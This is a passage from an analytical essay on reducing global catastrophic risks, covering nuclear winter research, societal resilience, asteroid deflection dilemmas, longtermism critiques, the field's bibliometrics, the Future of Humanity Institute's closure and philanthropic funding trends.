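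Hazard-based thinking probably leaves out good options, but those options tend to be the hardest to evaluate. Engineers can crash a spacecraft into an asteroid and measure how far it moves, whereas nobody can run a trial to find out how much a more varied food supply would lower the chance of global collapse.

### Nuclear winter, link by link

Scientists have studied nuclear winter for more than 40 years, and several very different measures could reduce the harm from it. The US Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), in which a committee of scientists reviewed the whole chain of events, from the first explosion to the effects on society. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

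The chain begins with what commanders decide to attack. The committee proposed four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that a country would fire about half its weapons, but commanders could fire far more or far fewer. They could aim at cities or at missile silos in open country, and cities contain much more to burn.

The flash from a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave can then blow the flames out, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires. Under some conditions, separate fires merge into a firestorm, which drives smoke upwards. The National Academies found that researchers have poor data on how much fuel modern cities contain and how rubble burns. Large city fires of the past may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.

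Only smoke that rises high enough can cool the planet for long. Rain and other processes remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but in the stratosphere it can last for years. The amount that matters is roughly a product of five factors:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose the true value of each of the five factors could be anywhere from half to twice the best estimate. If all five estimates were double the true values, the real amount of soot would be 1/32 of the forecast. For a war between the United States and Russia, modellers use a forecast of 150 million tonnes. The real amount would then be less than 5 million, about what they use for a small war between India and Pakistan. Five errors in the same direction are unlikely, but two or three alone would make the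 forecast four or eight times too high.

Scientists disagree sharply about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories have generally expected severe cooling, while those at US nuclear weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped this split, and faults the weapons laboratories for not working with civilian scientists. Ross may well be right, but we can't work out how high smoke would rise from the interests of the people studying it, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real.

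Scientists have a better understanding of how a given amount of soot would affect the climate. The National Academies call knowledge of climate dynamics "relatively robust" compared with the rest of the chain. Gaps remain, and forecasts of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model.

The best-known estimates of famine after nuclear war start from an assumed amount of soot. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled how six amounts, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect crops, livestock and fish. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) also assumes 5 and 150 million tonnes, and estimates the extra deaths from skin cancer.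 Neither study estimates how likely these amounts of soot are.

The final link is trade. A country that loses half its harvest might survive if others sell it food, or starve if they ban exports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion. How far these failures would spread depends on how governments and markets react. The National Academies see a paradox in that policy is most needed on the parts of the chain that depend on human behaviour, which are also the most uncertain.

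A second official review is under way. The UN General Assembly resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, adopted in December 2024, created an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war from the first days to decades later. Unlike the American committee, the panel will cover radiation. It can also commission new modelling and must identify where more research is needed. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*.

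The United Nations says its last study of this kind dates from 1988. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, a long-standing association of scientists concerned with weapons, described the panel's work as continuing in November 2026. The General Assembly will consider the panel's final report in 2027. The resolution does not ask the panel to compare ways of reducing the harm, so a funder would still have to work out what the findings mean for each measure.

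Arms control acts at the start of the chain. If states would fire about half their weapons, as the American committee assumed, halving an arsenal would halve the number of explosions, unless commanders fired a larger share to compensate. Arms control would save lives even if no soot rose high enough to cool the climate. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) describes a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who thinks that the explosions alone could kill hundreds of millions of people if they occurred in populated areas.

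The value of food stores depends on how cold it gets and how long the cold lasts. A stock that could feed the world for one year would cover a 20% shortfall for five years, but a 90% shortfall for only about 13 months. The stock would have to reach the people who needed it, so its value also depends on trade, which is uncertain.

Resilient foods are those that people could produce with much less sunlight, such as seaweed or sugar made in converted paper mills. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that low-cost resilient foods could provide adequate diets even in an extreme food catastrophe. The finding assumes an effective response in which production grows quickly, so factories, the power supply and governments would have to keep working.

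Frost-resistant crops need less new industry. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand's current production of such crops could supply 74% of its people's dietary energy if a war caused no nuclear winter, but only 29% in a severe one. Wheat and carrots grown on 38% of the country's cropland could provide a reduced but plausibly acceptable diet even in the severe case, if farmers switched crops in time.

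Research on nuclear winter could itself help prevent nuclear war. Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that a country launching a successful first strike would suffer from the cooling it caused, and would therefore hesitate to attack. The physicist Edward Teller replied that the climate effects were too uncertain to support such conclusions. This deterrent works only if leaders believe the forecast, whether or not it is correct.

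### What helps a society survive

Some measures aim to help a society through any global shock. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of electricity or digital systems.

Their database search returned 3,200 documents, of which only 75 were relevant. Invited experts added 77 more from their own knowledge, about half of the evidence. The team counted something as a resilience factor if any document mentioned it even once, whether the support was a historical case, a computer model or a theoretical argument. The team had planned to record the type of evidence for every document in a standard form, but found the literature too varied.

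The factors that recur most often in the documents are isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation. Australia comes out best overall, although no country is resilient to everything. The number of documents that mention a factor shows how much attention it has had from researchers, but a funder needs to know how much it would help.

COVID-19 provided a rare test of pandemic preparedness. Jehn's *no place to hide*, a summary of the review, reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places 194.3, even though islands generally scored worse on an index of health security. Experts' ratings of preparedness therefore missed something important. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it also did far better, but some of them were islands, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to policy and how much to geography.

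Many of the factors conflict. An isolated country can shut out a disease, but help will be slow to arrive if its power grid fails. Small farms that use little fertiliser can keep going when industry stops, but they normally produce less food. Jehn argues that no simple ranking of countries is possible, because it would require deciding whether low inequality matters more than making fertiliser at home, which is partly a question of values.

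Jehn favours good government and decentralisation, which countries can change and which help against every kind of catastrophe in the review. This is sensible advice for a government that wants these things anyway. It is less useful to a foundation with $10 million, which would need to know how much a grant could improve a country's government and how many lives that would save.

### When a defence creates a new danger

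Some measures could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994), Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so an attacker could choose from many that would otherwise miss. They thought the danger of misuse could exceed that of a natural impact, and opposed building such a system too early.

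The chance that an asteroid at least 5 kilometres across will hit the Earth is about 1 in 60,000 per century. A system that stopped nine out of ten such asteroids would remove a risk of about 1 in 67,000 per century. But humanity would be safer without the system if the chance of somebody using it to cause an equally large impact were higher than that.

Misuse seems unlikely for several reasons. Steering an asteroid into a particular planet is harder than making one miss. It would probably take years, and the world's telescopes could observe the attempt. Any state able to do it would have quicker ways to destroy its enemies. Pushing a 5-kilometre asteroid is also much harder than pushing a small one.

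These points weaken the dilemma considerably, but they do not show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 67,000. The chance that an argument about politics is wrong could easily be higher than that. The safest course is to look for asteroids first and build a large deflection system only after finding one on course for Earth, provided the search gives enough warning.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

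The deflection dilemma involves a side effect that people have identified, but actions also have side effects that nobody can trace. Any act changes who meets whom, which children are born and what those children do, for as long as there are people. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that most such effects need not trouble anyone. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might not helping. There is no reason to expect one more than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out.

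Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Her argument, applied to a measure such as storing food for a nuclear winter, runs as follows:

- The value of the measure depends on all its consequences, however distant.
- The distant consequences may well outweigh the ones people can foresee.
- There are specific reasons to expect the distant consequences to be good, and different specific reasons to expect them to be bad.
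- Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other.
- Nobody therefore knows whether the measure would do more good than harm.

Food stores could help civilisation recover after a war, but they could also make leaders more willing to fight one. Early campaigners had a similar fear that civil defence would weaken the case for arms control. The two effects of food stores work through different mechanisms of unknown strength, so we cannot assume that they cancel out, as we might with the chances that an action will lead to or prevent the birth of a tyrant.

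One can reject the claim that all consequences count. Someone who thinks governments owe more to people alive today can support food stores without working out how the stores will affect the distant future. One can also doubt that distant effects are large, since most effects of most acts seem to fade. That is plausible for a road crossing, but not for a measure that determines whether humanity survives.

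Another reply is that a rational person always has some probability for each outcome, even if it is only a guess, and so can always work out which option is better on average. Greaves finds such precise numbers arbitrary in these cases. The alternative is to use a range of probabilities, but then the ranking of options may change within the range. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines a permissive rule under which an option is acceptable unless another is better on every probability in the range.

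In the earlier choice between nuclear and pathogen programmes, the pathogen programme would remove more risk on average even if Ord's estimates had only a 5% chance of being right. Under the permissive rule, however, a foundation that could not narrow its range beyond "either Ord or the superforecasters" could choose either programme. The rule reflects how little people know, but it gives the foundation almost no guidance.

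In later work, Greaves was drawn to choosing measures for their effects on the distant future, such as reducing the risk of extinction, instead of hoping that the unplanned effects of other good deeds would turn out well. This helps only if people can tell which measures reduce the risk. Cluelessness therefore seems most serious for measures that change how rival governments behave, and less serious for something like a better vaccine, whose main effect is easier to predict and less likely to be reversed by side effects.

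### Effects that may not last

Christian Tarsney argues in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that even if a measure works as planned, later events may erase the difference it made. Preventing a catastrophe this century achieves little for the distant future if another kills everyone in the next. Preventing the collapse of civilisation may also make little lasting difference if people would have rebuilt it anyway.

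Tarsney starts from the claim that most of the value of preventing an existential catastrophe lies in the distant future. He then assumes that each year brings some chance, *r*, of an event that cancels the effect of a mitigation measure. The probability that the measure still matters after *t* years is therefore e^(−*rt*). If this probability falls faster than the value at stake grows, the measure's worth will depend mainly on the near future.

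If the value at stake is the same every year, the expected long-run value is

*p* × *v* ÷ *r*

where *p* is the chance that the measure makes the difference and *v* is the value of that difference per year. With *r* at 1% a year, the difference lasts 100 years on average. At 1 in 10,000 it lasts 10,000 years. If humanity spread through space at a steady speed, the value at stake would instead grow roughly with the cube of time, and the total would be proportional to 1 ÷ *r*⁴. Halving *r* would then multiply the value by 16.

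*r* may be very low, at least once humanity has spread out or learned to control its technology, but nobody knows. When *r* is uncertain, an unlikely low value can account for most of the average time a difference lasts. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *r* is 1 in 100 a year and a 1% chance that it is 1 in a million. The difference would then last about 10,100 years on average, and 99% of that average would come from the less likely value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for people who maximise expected value and accept this kind of reasoning. For others, it may depend on debatable claims about what the future will be like.

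Many mitigation measures can be justified without counting benefits in the distant future. The hypothetical $50 million programme described earlier reduced the risk of catastrophe by 2 in a million for each $1 million spent. If the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people alive, each $1 million saved 16,000 lives on average, at about $60 per life. At the low end of the range, the cost was still only about $2,000 per life. Tarsney's challenge has little force against such a programme. But those figures assumed that the programme removed between about 3% and 32% of the risk, and for most real measures nobody has shown a reduction of that size.

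### What research could settle

Ordinary research would resolve much of the uncertainty about nuclear winter. According to CISAC, Toon wants researchers to use satellite data on buildings to estimate how much fuel cities contain, and aircraft data on wildfires to learn how high smoke rises. He also wants them to measure the smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has done. The National Academies recommended that several US agencies support such work, but by October 2026 none had set up a programme.

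No measurement can show which cities a future leader would attack, or whether countries would share food afterwards, because the people involved have not made those decisions yet. The same is true of a state that might one day misuse an asteroid deflector. War games and historical cases can still reveal possibilities that planners had overlooked. The very distant effects of a measure are even harder to know, because no one will be able to check a forecast in time to learn from it.

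Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed about who was vulnerable to AI risks and who was responsible for dealing with them. The researchers think that better evidence could in principle settle the question of vulnerability, but that responsibility depends largely on values.

Good research can also make it harder to choose a measure. If measurements showed that little soot would reach the stratosphere, food stores would be less valuable as a defence against nuclear war, and a funder could spend the money elsewhere. But the same finding would weaken Sagan's reason for leaders not to strike first, so it might make a war more likely.

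## How much research there is and what it leaves out

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) showed how little attention academics paid to human extinction by comparing the numbers of papers on several topics in Scopus, a database of academic publications. There were far fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles or *Star Trek*.

The comparison is a poor guide to how much researchers know, because scientists can study how soot cools the climate or how a virus spreads without mentioning human extinction, while a zoologist writing about dung beetles will almost always name them. Someone choosing a mitigation measure needs to know whether anyone has studied it under any name.

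### Counting the field's papers

Jehn, Engler and colleagues made the first systematic count of this research in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Many were irrelevant, because people also write about existential risks to an industry or a single patient.

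The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more documents cite it. A book that 200 documents in the collection cite adds 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while an article that only two documents cite adds 1/2.

Software then grouped the strongly linked documents, and the researchers discarded groups that most of them thought irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original number. Roughly half of the documents had dropped out because they shared few or no references with the rest, so the researchers checked those by hand for anything important.

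The remaining documents formed ten clusters:

- the foundations of the field
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism
- reasoning about risk
- global resilience and food security
- risk management
- new biotechnologies

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. Some of these documents only mention the risks in passing, but a separate bibliography of articles that researchers tagged as relevant by hand shows a similar trend, so the growth is probably real.

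Output fell in 2020, although science as a whole had no such fall. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year. Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 drew researchers away from their usual topics, either to write about pandemics or to work on them outside academia. If so, the field had too few researchers to do more work on one hazard without doing less on the others.

About a quarter of each year's documents are about AI, or roughly 40 a year at the 2023 rate. Climate change is a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though fear of nuclear weapons helped start the field. Jehn and colleagues also found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse, and no document that examined a war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. By contrast, a study they cite of the United Nations digital library found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear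 war.

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom produced about 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of the authors are men, judging by their first names. The ten most prolific are all men, and Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most.

Small groups wrote most of the documents in two clusters, the foundations of the field and food security. Most of the food research builds on two papers from 2015, and Denkenberger co-wrote both. Ten papers from one team are weaker evidence than ten from separate teams, because one team could repeat the same mistake in all ten, for example about how quickly factories could switch to making food. A funder could pay an outside group to check the central results before spending much on resilient foods.

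The field also has no journal of its own. *Futures* comes closest, but it publishes work from the foundations cluster and little from the others, so its readers would miss most of the research on food and pandemics. Jehn and colleagues suggest starting a free-to-read journal. They concede that the field may be too small for one, and that researchers might make more useful connections by publishing in other disciplines' journals.

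### What the counts leave out

The apparent size of the field depends heavily on the database and the search. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" in Scopus up to 2024, and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". In Web of Science, they found 244 and 76. The Scopus results include at most 586 different documents, about a sixth of what Jehn and colleagues found in OpenAlex. Much of the difference is probably because the OpenAlex search covered full texts where available, and so picked up documents that use one of the terms only in passing.

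The two studies agree more closely on where the research comes from. Sundaram and Mani attribute 64.8% of the recent literature to the United States and the United Kingdom, 3.6% to southern and south-eastern Asia, 3.4% to South America and 1.1% to Africa. They looked only at work in English, which must lower some of these shares. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists one at Kyoto University and another at Peking University.

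A keyword search misses research that does not use the field's terms. For this reason, the dataset lacks one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, and most research on nuclear winter, which began decades before anyone spoke of existential risk.

Much of the technical research on AI safety appears on websites such as the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a small fraction of this work in traditional academic outlets. Sundaram and Mani write that some of the field's work circulates informally as Google Documents.

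These gaps make it hard to say whether AI gets too much attention. Adding the missing forum posts would raise AI's share of the literature, while adding the research on nuclear war would lower it.

The number of papers on a hazard is also a poor guide to how well people can deal with it. Asteroids are largely missing from the dataset, yet astronomers have searched for them for decades and NASA has tested a way to deflect one. A funder who treated a low count as a sign of neglect could pay for work that astronomers have already done.

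### Sparse or scattered

If the research a funder needs exists but is scattered, a few people can find and summarise it for much less than new experiments would cost. If the research is sparse, searching will not find the answer, so the funder must either pay for new work or choose without it.

*No Place to Hide?* reviews what makes places resilient. Experts had to supply about half of its documents, as one would expect with a scattered literature, but even the full set did not show how much each factor would help.

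Specialists have studied most of the hazards, often without using the terms of existential risk research. Climate scientists study soot, epidemiologists study outbreaks and ecologists study failing ecosystems. There seems to be much less research on the most extreme cases, or on how much a particular measure would reduce their probability. For example, an ecologist may study the collapse of fisheries without asking whether several such collapses could cause a global famine.

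The documents that do use the field's terms are often too general to fill this gap. Jehn and colleagues describe many of them as "quite high-level", and suggest that researchers writing technical studies see no need to mention the larger risks. A funder may therefore find a broad argument for protecting the food supply in one set of papers and the crop yield figures in another, with nothing connecting them.

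The sensible first step is to ask specialists outside the field what they already know. Jehn and colleagues propose a more ambitious step, regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Such assessments would help bring scattered research together, but without new studies they would have little to report on how well most measures work against a global catastrophe.

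### A narrow group and a narrow framework

What researchers choose to study affects which measures anyone considers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field has made these choices too narrowly. Both worked in the field at the time, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant framework in existential risk research the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

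These beliefs can determine which measure is chosen before anyone has good evidence about it. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. On that figure, a measure that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. That is more than almost any health programme a foundation could fund would save, even though nobody could detect a reduction that small.

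The definition of an existential catastrophe can also rule out some measures. Bostrom's 2013 definition included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. Anyone who accepts this definition has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on a powerful technology, since the ban could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

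Cremer and Kemp think this helps explain why researchers tend to prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. They doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which technologies will be safe, and they see no reason why fine-tuning the pace of many technologies should be easier than banning a few. They cite as a precedent for bans the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on the technology.

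One criticism of existential risk research is that it often lists hazards and asks whether each could kill everyone. This approach favours hazards for which people can imagine a complete story of extinction, such as an AI takeover, over those that would mostly make other problems worse, such as climate change. It also draws attention away from exposure and vulnerability.

Sundaram and Mani describe a dispute about volcanoes that shows how this could affect funding. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at 1 in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption that could threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. Both could be right, because the estimates are of different events. But a funder who saw only Ord's figure would have little reason to consider monitoring volcanoes or moving the cables and shipping routes near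 them.

Cremer and Kemp argue that these scholars seek influence and have won some, in response to the possible objection that they are exploring ideas rather than making official decisions. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risks, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister of Britain.

A better reply is that most measures do not depend on the disputed ethics. According to Jehn and colleagues, Baum concluded that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe, although some make sense only if the distant future matters.

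The evidence that one framework dominates the field is also weaker than it looks. Cremer and Kemp report that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while a paper by Liu and colleagues proposing an alternative had 24. But Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013, and the alternative only in 2018. Researchers can also cite Bostrom for a definition without sharing his ethics. Jehn and colleagues think this is probably why so much of the literature refers back to the field's founding works.

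Researchers do not always resist stopping a technology. Cremer and Kemp concede in a footnote that those who work on biological risks are often willing to halt dangerous research. They suspect that AI is treated differently because it is central to the techno-utopian future. Opinion on AI has since changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation in the field, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

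Foundations also have a practical reason to prefer protective technology. They can pay for a vaccine themselves, but only a government can ban an experiment. This could explain much of their preference even if they don't believe in utopia, though they can still fund research on how to make a ban work.

These replies cast doubt on the claim that a utopian ideology drives the field, but they do not address the objection to lists of hazards. Someone who asks only whether an eruption could end humanity will not look for ways to protect the ports beside a smaller volcano. The large share of papers on AI also fits the criticism, but Kemp co-wrote the bibliometric study, so this is not independent support.

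In a summary added to a reprint of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of "response risk", the danger that the field's advice will do more harm than good. They had earlier cited Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone, a system that an authoritarian state could take over. They want scholars to state their moral assumptions openly, bring in people with other views and give the public more say in decisions.

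Stating the assumptions would take almost no time or money and would show donors which rankings depend on ethics. Giving the public a say would take longer and might not lead to more effective measures. It still matters, most of all for measures such as mass surveillance, which would place heavy burdens on people who never agreed to them.

Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, ask the field to consider many of the same issues:

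1. How can scholars choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why put extreme technological risks ahead of other global problems, and what harm might the field do?
3. What are the different ways to study and manage these risks?
4. How can the field take a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to reduce the risks in practice?
6. How diverse is the field, and how would more diversity help?
7. How can it best reflect on these questions and communicate about them as it grows?

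They do not offer definitive answers. The bibliometric study has since provided figures on the field's diversity, but it cannot show whether a more varied group would choose better measures. To find out, someone could ask two differently composed groups to propose measures against the same hazard and compare the lists.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

On 16 April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005 with three years of funding. Its researchers had written some of the field's central works, including the papers on the anthropic shadow and on the upper limit on natural extinction risk.

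In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in its parent faculty, the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Oxford Times quotes Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, on the "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Sandberg wrote as an insider, and warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

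In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough found both the institute and the university at fault. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Another former employee wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

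In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom told Ough that the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure and gave the reason as a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford's public statement said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

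Nobody in these accounts says that the institute closed because it ran out of money. It sometimes could not use money that donors offered. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, had an offer of philanthropic funding to expand it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Receiving one small grant had taken reading and writing 308 emails, an amount of work that staff jokingly called "the Oxford".

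University rules also affected who could do the research. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The university's insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. Some of the narrowness that Cremer and Kemp criticised may have come from these hiring rules rather than from the researchers' beliefs.

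Much of the work has continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of the institute. By late 2024 Ord was working on AI governance at the university's Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

Many of the field's most prolific authors have worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The Cambridge centre has a new director, S.M. Amadae. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* includes a May 2026 announcement that Cambridge had helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, one of the field's neglected subjects.

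The Cambridge centre has also relied on outside donors to fund its leadership. Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, in a post funded for five years. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a summary of a $1 million grant, states that the centre could not have recruited a director without the institute's support.

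## How much money there is and who decides where it goes

The Cambridge centre needed an outside donor to pay for its director, and much of the field also depends on private donors. Estimates of annual global spending on reducing catastrophic risks range from tens of millions of dollars to more than a hundred billion, mostly because people count different things.

### What to count

The narrowest count of funding covers philanthropy aimed at global catastrophes, such as a grant to study food production after a nuclear war. A wider count adds government spending that reduces the risk while serving another purpose, such as funding for a public health laboratory. Companies also spend on safety, sometimes because it helps them sell their products.

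In biosecurity, the work of preventing and controlling disease outbreaks, the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than 3,000. These rough figures are mostly for 2023 and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| What the count includes | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| All biosecurity spending | $130 billion |
| Governments | up to $100 billion |
| The US government alone | $24 billion |
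| Philanthropy | $1 billion |
| Philanthropy aimed at the most extreme pandemics | $40 million |

Most of the $1 billion pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation provide about $700 million of it between them.

The larger figures are more relevant to a foundation considering funding surveillance, because a laboratory that tracks influenza for a health ministry might also detect an engineered virus. Hardly any other donors support protective equipment to keep power stations staffed in an extreme pandemic, so the last row is more relevant to a foundation considering that work. Nobody knows how much of the $130 billion would help in a pandemic far worse than COVID-19.

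Company spending is harder to add up. Firms that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for parts of dangerous pathogens, and they probably pay for most of this screening themselves. AI companies employ safety researchers. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its safety research in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. A method that stops an AI model from ignoring its instructions may reduce a catastrophic risk, but it also makes a better product, so there is no clear way to decide how much of a researcher's salary to count as spending on risk reduction.

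Space agencies provide nearly all the money for asteroid defence. For most other measures, a few philanthropists have decided what to try.

### From $100 million to more than $1 billion a year

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion, and he put spending aimed at existential risk at around $100 million. The comparison holds only if other spending that reduces the risk is left out, because governments may spend more on biosecurity alone than the world spends on ice cream. It is harder to dispute Ord's other comparison, that the international body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had four employees and an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

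AI safety began with even less. Sebastian Farquhar estimated in 2017 that the field had spent under $2 million in 2014 and would spend about $9 million in 2017. Much of the later growth came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started it in 2011. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so its total budget overstates what it spends on catastrophic risks.

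Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives separate figures for the two risks the organization funds most. The totals for all causes come from several sources, including *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
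| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| All causes | over $650 million | over $1 billion | about $2 billion expected |

On these figures, one foundation's commitments to two risks in 2026 will be more than ten times what Ord thought the world was spending on all existential risks in about 2020.

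Funding has not grown steadily. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed roughly $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

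Some organisations had to return money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back about $27 million to the bankrupt company. Open Philanthropy was badly placed to fill the gap because shares in Facebook's parent company, a large part of Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. It paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future and afterwards set a higher standard for them.

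Nuclear work lost its largest private funder for a different reason. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which had funded this work since the 1980s, announced that it would stop. Its evaluators had found no clear path to its main goal of ending the production of material usable in weapons. Christian Ruhl estimated for the charity adviser Founders Pledge that philanthropists had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear security. That is less than half the roughly $100 million it cost to make *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the first atomic bomb. Ruhl estimated that about $32 million a year would remain without MacArthur.

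The MacArthur Foundation withdrew its funding after a judgement about one strategy, although the danger of nuclear war had not fallen. Researchers working on quite different strategies lost their funding too, because the foundation had also been paying for their work.

### What the AI companies have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The company, its founders and its staff have all promised shares to good causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what each promise involves. The table values the promised shares at the offer price.

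| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding; recipients undecided |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares set aside; no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company's match for those pledges | about $46 billion | Paid in shares |

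Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing with the US financial regulator, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares, so a founder who wanted to give everything away at once would probably have to wait until late 2027.

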